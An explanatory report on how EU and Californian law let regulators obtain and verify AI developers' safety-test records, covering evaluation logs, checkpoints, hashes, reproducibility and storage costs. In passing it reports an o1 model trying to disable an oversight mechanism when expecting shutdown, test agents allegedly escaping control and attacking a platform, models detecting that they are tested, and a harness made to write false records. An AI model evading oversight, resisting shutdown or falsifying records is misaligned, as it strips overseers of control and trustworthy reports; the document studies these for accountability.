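# Record-keeping duties and regulator information requests for checking AI developers' safety reports after release

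## What safety reports claim and who may check them

A safety report is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes the dangers the developer tested for, the results, and why the developer considered release acceptable. Developers also call it a system card, a model card or a risk report. Much of what outsiders know about the dangers of the most capable models comes from these reports. The developers that write them also run many of the tests and earn money from the release.

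A safety report can be checked after release only if the test records still exist and an authority has a legal way to obtain them. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026) now address both conditions, in rather different ways.

### Models, tests and checkpoints

A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training or at release. Every test result describes one checkpoint. If a company runs its biology tests in March, trains the model for three more weeks and releases it in April, the March results describe an earlier checkpoint that is similar but not identical to the released model.

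A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, to test for a dangerous capability such as hacking, testers build a small isolated network, hide a secret string of characters on a locked server, and give the model a command line and the instruction to find the string. The model types commands, reads the responses and tries again until it submits an answer or runs out of allowed steps. A script marks the run a success if the string is right. Because the model's choices vary randomly between runs, the testers repeat the exercise, say 100 times. The evaluation log is the stored record of these runs. It contains the inputs, outputs, commands, settings, scoring and exact model version. A transcript is the part of the log that shows a single run from first input to last output.

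Elicitation is the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. A model that fails the hacking test with a bare instruction may pass it with better tools, hints on method or some extra training on similar puzzles. The number of tries also matters. A model that succeeds in 6% of single runs has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs. A low score can therefore result from a weak model or weak elicitation, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described the evaluation methods of the time as "nascent and ad hoc" and held back by a limited set of elicitation techniques. It also pointed to new evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, in which case a good score may overstate how safely the model behaves elsewhere.

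### Four kinds of claim

Safety reports mix statements that call for quite different evidence, often within one paragraph.

The simplest kind of claim is about a result, such as "the model succeeded in 6 of 100 runs." According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI stated in its safety report for o1 that the model tried to switch off an oversight mechanism 5% of the time in a scenario where it expected to be shut down. An examiner can settle a claim like this with the evaluation log, by counting the successes and reading transcripts to see whether the scoring was right. A script can mark a run as failed when a tool crashed or when the model found the string but submitted it with a stray space. Running the test again is less conclusive, because six successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 3% to 12%. An examiner who repeats the test and gets ten successes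 has therefore not shown that the developer's claim was false.

An accurate result can also mislead if the developer left out others. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after AI agents that the company was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed 27. Checking that allegation requires the records of all the incidents, including those OpenAI did not disclose publicly.

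"We tested the released version" is a claim about procedure. Checking it requires knowing which checkpoint the testers used, on what date, with what settings and under whose supervision; the test results hardly matter. The best evidence is a record that ties the test to the product, such as a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file changes. If the hash in the evaluation log matches the hash of the released weights, the claim holds. The evidence for claims about supervision is messier and consists of access logs, alerts and staff messages. The lawsuit against OpenAI depends partly on a claim of this kind. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that the company assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant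 oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the testing environment.

Logs cannot settle a judgement such as "the risk is low", because it rests not only on results but also on assumptions about who might misuse the model, how well the safeguards will hold and how much danger counts as low. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross its own threshold for high risk. Two competent biologists could read the same scores and disagree about whether the models had crossed it. An authority can still check whether the cited results exist, whether staff objected and whether the company knew of a test with contrary results. Such facts are relevant under California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law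 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Internal documents from before the release are the natural evidence of good faith and reasonableness.

Claims of adherence say that a developer followed its safety framework, which is its standing published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. Each can be broken down into claims of the other kinds. In early 2025 Anthropic's framework required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That May the company added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anyone checking whether Anthropic had kept to its policy would need the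 version of the framework in force on the release date, the test results relevant to whether the stricter safeguards were required, the record of who decided what, and proof that the safeguards were running when customers got access. Adherence is easier to check against the records when a framework promises something specific, such as testing every model before release, than when it promises "appropriate measures", because a claim to have taken such measures is close to another judgement.

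### Keeping, reporting, requesting and testing

Whether an authority sees this evidence depends on four legal instruments. A duty to keep records requires the developer to create or preserve a file, even if nobody asks for it. A duty to report requires the developer to send something to an authority unprompted, on a schedule or after an event such as a serious incident. A power to request information lets the authority name the documents or answers it wants and set a deadline. A power to test the model lets officials, or experts they appoint, run their own evaluations.

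The AI Act contains all four. Providers must keep technical documentation that includes the testing process and evaluation results (European Commission, *Article 53*). Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and information. If these prove insufficient, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, it can evaluate the model, with access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) treats the information request as the foundation of the whole structure, because without reliable information the regulator cannot tell whether a provider is meeting its obligations.

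SB 53 requires developers to publish documents and file reports, but its only express retention rule covers the passages they redact from the published documents. It gives no state office an express power to request evaluation records or test a model, so state investigators must rely on general tools such as subpoenas.

The duty to keep records matters because a regulator can obtain only records that still exist. Suppose the EU regulator asks for the transcripts behind "6 of 100 runs", but the developer deleted them two months after release to save storage. The request is probably lawful, because the power described on the European Commission's *Article 91* page covers both the documentation that the Act requires providers to draw up and "any additional information" necessary for assessing compliance. The developer risks a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, but a truthful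 reply that the transcripts no longer exist is arguably none of these. If no retention duty covered the transcripts, deleting them may not have broken any rule either. The developer can still write an account of what they contained, but that account would be another claim from the same company.

A duty to report has a similar weakness, because the developer chooses the words and usually sends a summary. If the checkpoint still exists, outside experts can repeat the hacking test and judge the model's ability for themselves. But they will not learn what the developer had seen when it decided to release the model, which is the issue in a dispute about good faith.

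### The authorities and the developers they cover

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. It has more than 125 staff, according to the Commission's *European AI Office* page. However, Christoph considers the office badly under-resourced for its mandate and describes the unit overseeing the riskiest models as small.

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports that SB 53 requires. Developers use the portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page to confidentially submit notices of critical safety incidents and summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

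Only the California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue for penalties under SB 53. His first big case against an AI developer over loss of control, the OpenAI suit, rests on the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit followed an investigative subpoena, which his department, the California Department of Justice, announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

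Both laws determine which developers they cover mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU figures below come from the European Commission's *Article 51* page and *General FAQ*, and the Californian figures come from the text of SB 53.

| Category | Law | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model | AI Act | As a guide, more than 10^23 operations, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text |
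| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | AI Act | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can also designate a model below that |
| Frontier developer | SB 53 | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Large frontier developer | SB 53 | A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations thus carries the EU's extra duties but falls outside SB 53. The EU threshold creates only a presumption, and a provider can argue that its model lacks the capabilities the threshold is meant to indicate. Revenue does not affect the EU's classification, but in California it determines how much a safety report must contain. Every frontier developer there must publish basic facts about a new model, but only those with enough revenue to count as large must add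 summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results.

The AI Act applies to companies anywhere that place a model on the EU market, and publishing the weights openly does not exempt a model with systemic risk. The AI Office could enforce these rules only from 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in WSGR Data Advisor.

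### "Trust but verify"

California's approach dates from September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required annual audits by independent assessors. He asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of 17 June 2025 endorsed no particular bill, but it gave the debate its slogan, "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues use the phrase to mean drawing on what developers know about their own models while making sure that others can independently validate the developers' claims.

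Their case for the second half rests largely on history. Oil companies did not fully share what they knew about climate change with policymakers, and tobacco companies suppressed independent research. They do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but they argue that when only the seller holds the data, nobody else can tell an honest assessment from a convenient one. They think publication alone does not solve this, because a developer can publish only what it knows, so they also want outside evaluators, with legal protection for their work. They acknowledge risks, including the exposure of trade secrets and security weaknesses, and suggest that some information should go only to a government agency or a trusted auditor.

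SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, credits the working group with "sound principles" and adopts a good part of its program, but less of the part on verification. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. According to an analysis by a committee of the California Assembly, the bill's drafters dropped them to address opponents' concerns. Large developers must say to what extent they involved third-party evaluators, but they need not involve any. The working group's report had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as three key instruments for increasing transparency. The legislature's findings in the statute's preamble repeat that sentence almost word for word but omit third-party evaluations.

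## Which evaluation logs and checkpoints to keep

If a developer reports six successes in 100 runs of a hacking test, an examiner who wants to check that figure later has to know which model attempted which puzzles, with what help, what counted as a success and whether there were other runs. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, takes a general rule from professional auditing that a claim should specify, before anyone looks at the evidence, the policy it refers to, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and how to decide. The examiner can then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. "Our agent is safe" fails this rule because it specifies none of these things. Even a well-specified claim can be undecidable if a record is missing.

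The closest thing to a public checklist is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which sets out 28 criteria for describing chemical and biological tests in safety reports. The criteria cover what developers publish, not what they store, but a developer cannot publish a detail that nobody recorded. A report can meet all the criteria even if the tests were poor. Most of the criteria suit tests of hacking or other abilities equally well.

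### The contents of an evaluation log

The log has to identify the exact checkpoint, and a product name is too vague for that. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state whether any tested version was identical to the released one and, if none was, to estimate the difference in ability. Their sample text gives each version a timestamp down to the second. A hash of the weights is better, since anyone with the file can recompute it. Developers often compress weights before serving them to customers, storing each number in fewer bits, and the compressed file has a different hash. In that case, the log needs both hashes and a record of the conversion.

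The log should include the exact text of the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any user input) and a list of the safeguards that were active. If a content filter blocked half of the answers in a biology test, the low score is poor evidence of what the model knows.

A benchmark's name does not tell an examiner exactly which questions the model was given. According to McCaslin and colleagues, OpenAI used a biology benchmark called ProtocolQA in its safety report for the o3 model, but replaced the original multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. The research group Epoch AI notes that, because of infrastructure trouble, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. A model that solves 70% of 477 problems would solve between 67% and 71% of the full set, depending on the missing 23. An examiner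 therefore needs the task files, the answer key and a list of whatever the testers left out.

Tools and environment can matter even more. The coding-tool company Cursor reran two coding benchmarks after hiding each project's later history and blocking most internet access, because a model could use either to look up the published fix. On one benchmark, these restrictions changed Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than one point and Opus 4.8 Max's by 9.1 points. Computing resources alone can have a similar effect. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports internal experiments in which scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, differed by six points between the best-resourced and worst-resourced setups. The developer should therefore keep an image of the test machine (a saved copy of its files and software), the network rules, and the limits on memory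 and time.

Developers should record the sampling settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and the maximum length of an answer. They should also record how many attempts the model had at each task and whether the score counts all attempts or only the best.

The log should include every transcript, even those from discarded runs. Testers sometimes have good reason to discard a run, such as a tool crash, but exclusions can also distort the result. If a developer runs the hacking test 120 times, gets 15 successes, and then discards 20 runs that include nine of the successes, it can report 6 successes in 100 runs, and the remaining transcripts will match that figure. An examiner can judge the exclusions only if the developer kept the discarded transcripts, the reason for each exclusion and the name of the person who made it. *The 2026 Singapore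 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. Reasoning traces are especially useful in safety tests because they may show that the model suspected it was being tested.

A score also depends on the grader. The log should contain the code of any grading script or, if another AI model did the grading, that model's version, its instructions and every grade it gave. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognized answers from their own model family and scored them more generously. For human graders, they want to know the graders' qualifications, their instructions and how often they disagreed. Regrading is the cheapest serious check available, because an examiner with the transcripts and grading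 materials can regrade the whole test without running the model.

Records of elicitation effort should cover the prompts, tools and extra training that the testers tried, the hours they spent, and the methods that failed. If the failed methods are not recorded, an examiner cannot tell whether the testers stopped at the first prompt that worked or at the first that gave a reassuringly low score.

The last item is the sign-off, which records who reviewed the results, when, what they concluded and who objected. Two of the STREAM criteria cover how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment and whether there were notable disagreements. These records are evidence of good faith, though they do not verify a score.

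### Which versions of the model to keep

The checkpoints to keep are the released weights, since claims about the product concern them, and any earlier checkpoints that were tested, since many reported scores come from those. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample safety policy that the nonprofit evaluator wrote for an imaginary developer, schedules light testing at every doubling of effective compute (roughly, the training computation adjusted for better methods), after each later training phase, and before the model gets new tools or new internal users. Going from a thousandth of the final compute to the full amount takes ten doublings, so a developer that followed such a policy could easily test 20 checkpoints before release. Developers also save many checkpoints during training in case of a crash, but no claim depends on the ones that nobody tested.

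Developers often test for dangerous knowledge on a variant that they have not trained to refuse, because refusals hide what the model can do. This variant does not always score higher than the version with safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI safety report in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because training a model to answer everything also damages it somewhat. An examiner therefore needs the variant to reproduce its reported score, and also needs the released model, whose abilities the variant's score may understate.

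The safeguards around the model, such as filters that scan questions and answers, are separate software that developers can change at any time without changing the weights. If a developer reports that the filters blocked 99% of dangerous requests at launch, a checker needs the filters, their thresholds and the system prompt used at launch.

Public access to a model usually ends while people still want to check its safety report. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, examined 22 model retirements at three providers and found a median of 16.4 months between release and retirement. Seventeen of the 22 models were retired less than two years after release. Outsiders can no longer run a retired model, but the company may still have the weights.

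Testing a successor in place of the original model is risky. Ku and Siddiqui compared Llama 3.3 70B with the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which the hosting company Groq recommends as a replacement, on 50 cases that each called for an approval or a refusal. In 19 cases (38%), the two models usually gave opposite decisions. That figure is only a rough guide, because the comparison is small, the researchers devised it after the data existed, and the two models ran with different settings. But it is enough to show that a successor's answers are poor evidence of what its predecessor would have done.

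In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything seen at other AI labs. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

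Anthropic gave several reasons for the commitment, including research on past models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Auditing was not among them, and the commitment's scope reflects that. A near-final checkpoint that the company tested in March and never released is not covered unless staff used it heavily. Nor is a variant without refusals that served only for testing. The company also promised to keep transcripts of its interview with each model at retirement, but the commitment does not mention evaluation logs or the software needed to run the model as it ran at the time.

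### Why the weights alone may not reproduce a result

An examiner who loads the right weights and asks the same question can get a different answer, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the word it rates most probable. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two candidate words are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ too.

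Thinking Machines Lab asked one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City.

Hardware can change a model's test scores as well as the wording of its answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero in 12 setups that differed only in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a short mathematics competition test had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the setups. The standard deviation was only about one point on a longer mathematics test,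 so a short test with long answers seems to be close to the worst case. With 32-bit arithmetic in place of the 16-bit format that developers commonly use, the variation vanished on the short test and fell to about a tenth of a point on the longer one.

Software can also remove much of the problem. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the routines increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller overhead of about 34%. However, *DiFR* (2025) notes that an exact comparison works only if the model, the software and the device all stay the same. A developer has to arrange this when it runs the original test, because switching to the routines two years later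 will make the new answers consistent with one another but not with the old ones.

Even if the developer did not plan ahead, an examiner may still be able to link a transcript to a checkpoint. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of answers from OpenAI's models, generated with a fixed random seed, that differed at only a small number of positions. An examiner could therefore feed a stored transcript back through the stored weights, one token at a time, and check whether the model would have chosen nearly all of the recorded tokens. A close match would be good evidence that this checkpoint produced the transcript, and the check would take far less computation than repeating the test.

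Tests of agents, in which a model takes many steps with tools, are harder to repeat because one different command early on can lead to a different strategy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran a benchmark of 500 coding tasks ten times in each of 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their length, and setting the temperature to zero did not help. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports two evaluations of the same checkpoint, in which scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

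A rerun therefore requires more than an archived checkpoint. The developer should store the serving software and an image of the test machine with the checkpoint, and record the number format, the type and number of chips, and the batch settings. If the agent used live websites, the developer should also keep copies of the pages. Even with all of this, a rerun produces a new estimate rather than the results the developer saw before release.

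### What storage costs

To illustrate the scale of storage involved, suppose a developer keeps 20 checkpoints of a model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), storing each parameter in 2 bytes. It also keeps the transcripts of 50 evaluations with 1,000 runs each, at 100,000 tokens a run and 4 bytes a token. Assume that storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, roughly what large cloud companies have long charged for ordinary online storage.

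| Stored item | Calculation | Size | Assumed cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 10^12 parameters × 2 bytes | 2 TB | $480 |
| Twenty checkpoints | 20 × 2 TB | 40 TB | $9,600 |
| All transcripts | 50 × 1,000 × 100,000 × 4 bytes | 20 GB | $4.80 |

Storing the transcripts costs only a few dollars. The example may underestimate their size, because the 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues came to 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run. At 4 bytes a token, all of those runs would still take up only about 100 GB and cost $25 a year to store. Images of the test machines take up more space. If each of the 50 evaluations needed 100 GB for them, they would total 5 TB and cost $1,200 a year. Even if storage cost ten times as much as assumed, keeping the 20 checkpoints would cost less than $100,000 a year, which is trivial for a company that can train a trillion-parameter model.

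Anthropic called preserving weights a "small and low-cost first step". The company says it retires old models because keeping them available to the public is costly and complex, but an examiner needs only enough hardware to run one old model for a few days. The larger expense is probably staff time, since somebody has to index the records, secure them and keep old software working.

### Proving that nobody changed the records

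Stored records are of little use in a dispute if the developer could have edited them. The simplest protection is for the developer to compute a hash of every log and checkpoint on release day and give the list to an outsider, such as a regulator. Years later, an examiner can recompute the hashes and compare them with the list. An outsider needs to hold a copy because a developer with the only list could change a transcript, compute a new hash and replace the old one. Hashes of files this large reveal practically nothing about their contents, so the developer can also publish them.

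A trusted timestamp is an independent service's signature on a file's hash and the current time. It proves that the file existed by then. This would expose, for example, a sign-off memo written after an incident but dated before the release.

Developers produce records continuously, so they also need a log that lets staff add entries but reveals any removal. One method chains the entries by including each one's hash in the next, so a later change to any entry breaks every link after it. Another, the Merkle tree, hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole log. About 20 hashes are enough to prove that a given entry belongs to a log of a million. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working prototype of a tamper-evident log that covers a model's development and use, from extra training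 to deployment, and concludes that developers could add it to their existing systems with modest effort.

Unlike these methods, escrow makes it possible to recover a deleted file, because a third party keeps a full copy even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind. For weights, one party could hold an encrypted copy and another the key, so that neither could run the model alone.

### What a hash cannot show

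A valid hash shows that a file has not changed since it was hashed, but the file may have been false or incomplete from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with an agent harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and records what happens. They added a hash chain to the harness's records and then made the harness write false ones. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness left out the model's reply and 14 in which it inserted a sentence the model had never produced.

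Records can also be incomplete without bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply if the model tries to make several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, Dai and colleagues found that 19 records lacked tool calls for this or a related reason, though each looked complete. None of the 16 agent frameworks they audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

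Careful reading often fails to reveal that a record has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered records in one place each, the best-performing AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the untouched ones. A human panel flagged 37% and 10%. Alterations were much easier to detect with a second record, written outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms in 84 untouched records.

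Zhao gives a short proof that signatures and hashes on a developer's own log entries cannot establish that the log is complete. An agent that did only what its log contains could have the same log, with the same valid signatures and hashes, as an agent that also did something forbidden and left it out. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from the log alone. Refuting a claim is easier, since a single reliable record of a violation may be enough. If a safety report states that the model never left its test environment, one firewall entry showing that it did can disprove the claim, but proving the claim requires evidence that would have captured any escape.

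For a safety evaluation, the second record could come from the servers that run the model, since they handle every request even if the test software doesn't save it. If the servers logged 120 sessions and the developer produces 100 transcripts, the examiner can ask about the other 20. The comparison is much less useful if the same team controls both records. A stronger check would be for an outside party to issue a numbered permit before each run, so that the developer would have to explain any missing number.

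Special hardware can tie a result to a model more tightly. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out a design for public agencies that use AI to score grant applications. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that measures the software loaded into it and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. An outsider can then verify when the scoring took place, whether it used the approved model, scoring rules and prompt, and whether anyone edited the output, all without seeing the model. The same design for safety tests would come close to settling whether a developer tested the released version. It would not stop the developer from running the sealed test repeatedly and submitting only the most reassuring result, unless every run left a trace that the developer could not remove.

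In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any materially significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet achievable, for technical and organizational reasons. They recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, though at both levels auditors still take some of what the company tells them on trust. In their summary, they call for access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, but set no period for keeping test logs.

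### Objections to keeping so much

The most serious objection to keeping checkpoints is that criminals or foreign states can steal them, and the variants without refusals are the most dangerous to lose. METR's example policy protects weights with encryption, limits on unmonitored staff access, and, for a model capable of serious cyberattacks, a security standard from the research organization RAND that aims to stop most attackers. An archived copy can also stay offline, which makes it easier to guard than a model that serves customers. Deleting a checkpoint is still safer than archiving it, so the objection is strong for the most capable recent variants. The objection weakens with time, since METR's policy requires strong protection only for models at least as capable as some model that anyone can download, and most checkpoints will eventually fall below that threshold.

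Transcripts can be hazardous too, since the transcript of a successful biology test may contain usable instructions for making a pathogen. This is a good reason not to publish them but a weak reason to destroy them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many evaluation details with outside organizations of this kind.

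Personal data is less of a problem in evaluation logs than in most corporate records, because the tasks are usually artificial. It still appears in tests that use real conversations, in incident records and wherever graders and staff are named. Zhao suggests that the second, independent record contain only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on access and retention. Deleting a name from a file changes the file's hash, but a developer that hashes each field separately can delete one field and still prove that the others are intact. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* names differential privacy, which adds calculated noise to data so that nobody can pick out an individual, as a direction for future research on sensitive logs. Differential privacy suits statistics better than transcripts that an examiner must read word for word.

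Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty. Brundage and colleagues propose that a few members of the audit team inspect the most sensitive material on company premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system summarize what the company cannot share directly. On-site inspection seems better for transcripts, because the AI readers in the study by Dai and colleagues accepted many altered records as genuine.

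A developer that wants to keep less can start by deleting untested training checkpoints, which take up the most space and support no published claim. Next it could delete older variants without refusals, provided it keeps their transcripts and lodges their hashes first. It should delete the transcripts, grading code and sign-off records last, because they cost almost nothing to store and a rerun cannot replace them.

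## What records EU law requires developers to hold

The AI Act requires developers to describe their tests and results in writing and to hand over the description on request, but it does not mention transcripts, grading code or weights. Read literally, it would let a developer delete the transcripts and still have a complete file. The Code of Practice, a voluntary EU rulebook of July 2025 that most of the best-known Western developers have signed, goes further in places. Most usefully, signatories promise to give the AI Office samples of the raw inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

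The Act places these duties on a model's "provider", usually the company that developed it. Several depend on when the provider places the model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU.

### What the technical documentation must contain

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must write technical documentation and keep it current. The documentation has to cover how the provider trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The provider has to hand it over only if the AI Office or a national authority requests it. Models with public weights and a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they pose systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and simplified documentation for smaller companies, according to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's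 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The consolidated text on the European Commission's website marks no change to Article 53.

An annex, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, lists the minimum contents. Section 1 applies to all providers and covers the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, training method, computing resources and energy use, among other things. It requires little about testing. The provider must give information on the test data, including its source, its amount and how the provider selected it, but the list does not include scores. Since Article 53 mentions results, a provider that left them out would probably break the law. How much detail the provider must give is unclear, because the annex requires information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". For an ordinary model, one sentence with the score and a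 paragraph about the test questions might be enough.

Section 2 sets further requirements for models with systemic risk. Their providers must describe in detail their evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe in detail how they arranged adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and how they adapted the model, for example by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). For the hacking test that produced six successes in 100 runs, this documentation should explain the isolated network, the rule for counting a success, the result and the test's known weaknesses, but it need not include any of the commands the model typed. Section 2 also does not expressly require providers to identify the checkpoint they tested, so they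 may have no record to support a claim such as "we tested the released version".

Article 55, as consolidated in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. The adversarial testing clause is the closest the Act comes to requiring a record of the test itself. Annex XI requires only a description of the measures for such testing, which suggests that providers need not keep a record of what happened in each test, though one could argue that documenting a test includes keeping that record.

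The cybersecurity duty covers the weights only to protect them from theft, so it does not stop a provider from deleting them. The Code makes this explicit by requiring signatories to keep up their security measures until they publish the weights or securely delete them.

The Act singles out computing resources and energy use as the one area where documentation should be "comparable and verifiable", and the Commission may prescribe how to measure them. The Act makes no similar provision for test scores.

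### Where the ten-year period comes from

Article 53 sets no retention period for providers. The Act's only ten-year rule for general-purpose models is in Article 54, and it applies to the authorised representatives of providers based outside the EU. These providers must appoint a representative inside the EU before placing a model on the market. The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model is placed on the market. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

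The representative must verify that the provider has drawn up the documentation and met its other duties. If the AI Office sends a reasoned request, the representative must give it whatever is necessary to demonstrate compliance. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why.

Oddly, the Act requires the representative of an American or Chinese company to keep the file for ten years but sets no period for a company based in the EU, such as France's Mistral AI. A European provider must presumably keep the file for as long as it offers the model, because it has to update the file and produce it on request. It is less clear whether the provider must still keep it after withdrawing the model. The Act has separate articles on keeping documentation and automatically generated logs, but they cover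 high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Because the legislators wrote explicit retention duties for those systems, it is hard to argue that Article 53 contains an implied one.

The representative's copy has some value as evidence, because a provider cannot secretly rewrite a file that someone else also holds. But the protection is weak, since the provider chooses the representative and supplies the file. Article 54 also does not specify whether the representative must keep old versions. An examiner checking a claim from 2026 needs the documentation as it stood then, but providers have to keep it current, so a file from 2028 may describe newer tests.

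### The Model Documentation Form

The Code of Practice deals with part of this problem. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's* (2025), and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the Act, providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until European standards exist. However, the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", a passage also in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025).

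Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to have documented all the information listed in the Model Documentation Form by the time they place a model on the market, though they may use their own format. They must update the information when it changes and keep previous versions until ten years after the model reached the market. An examiner can then see what the company had written at release and what it changed afterwards.

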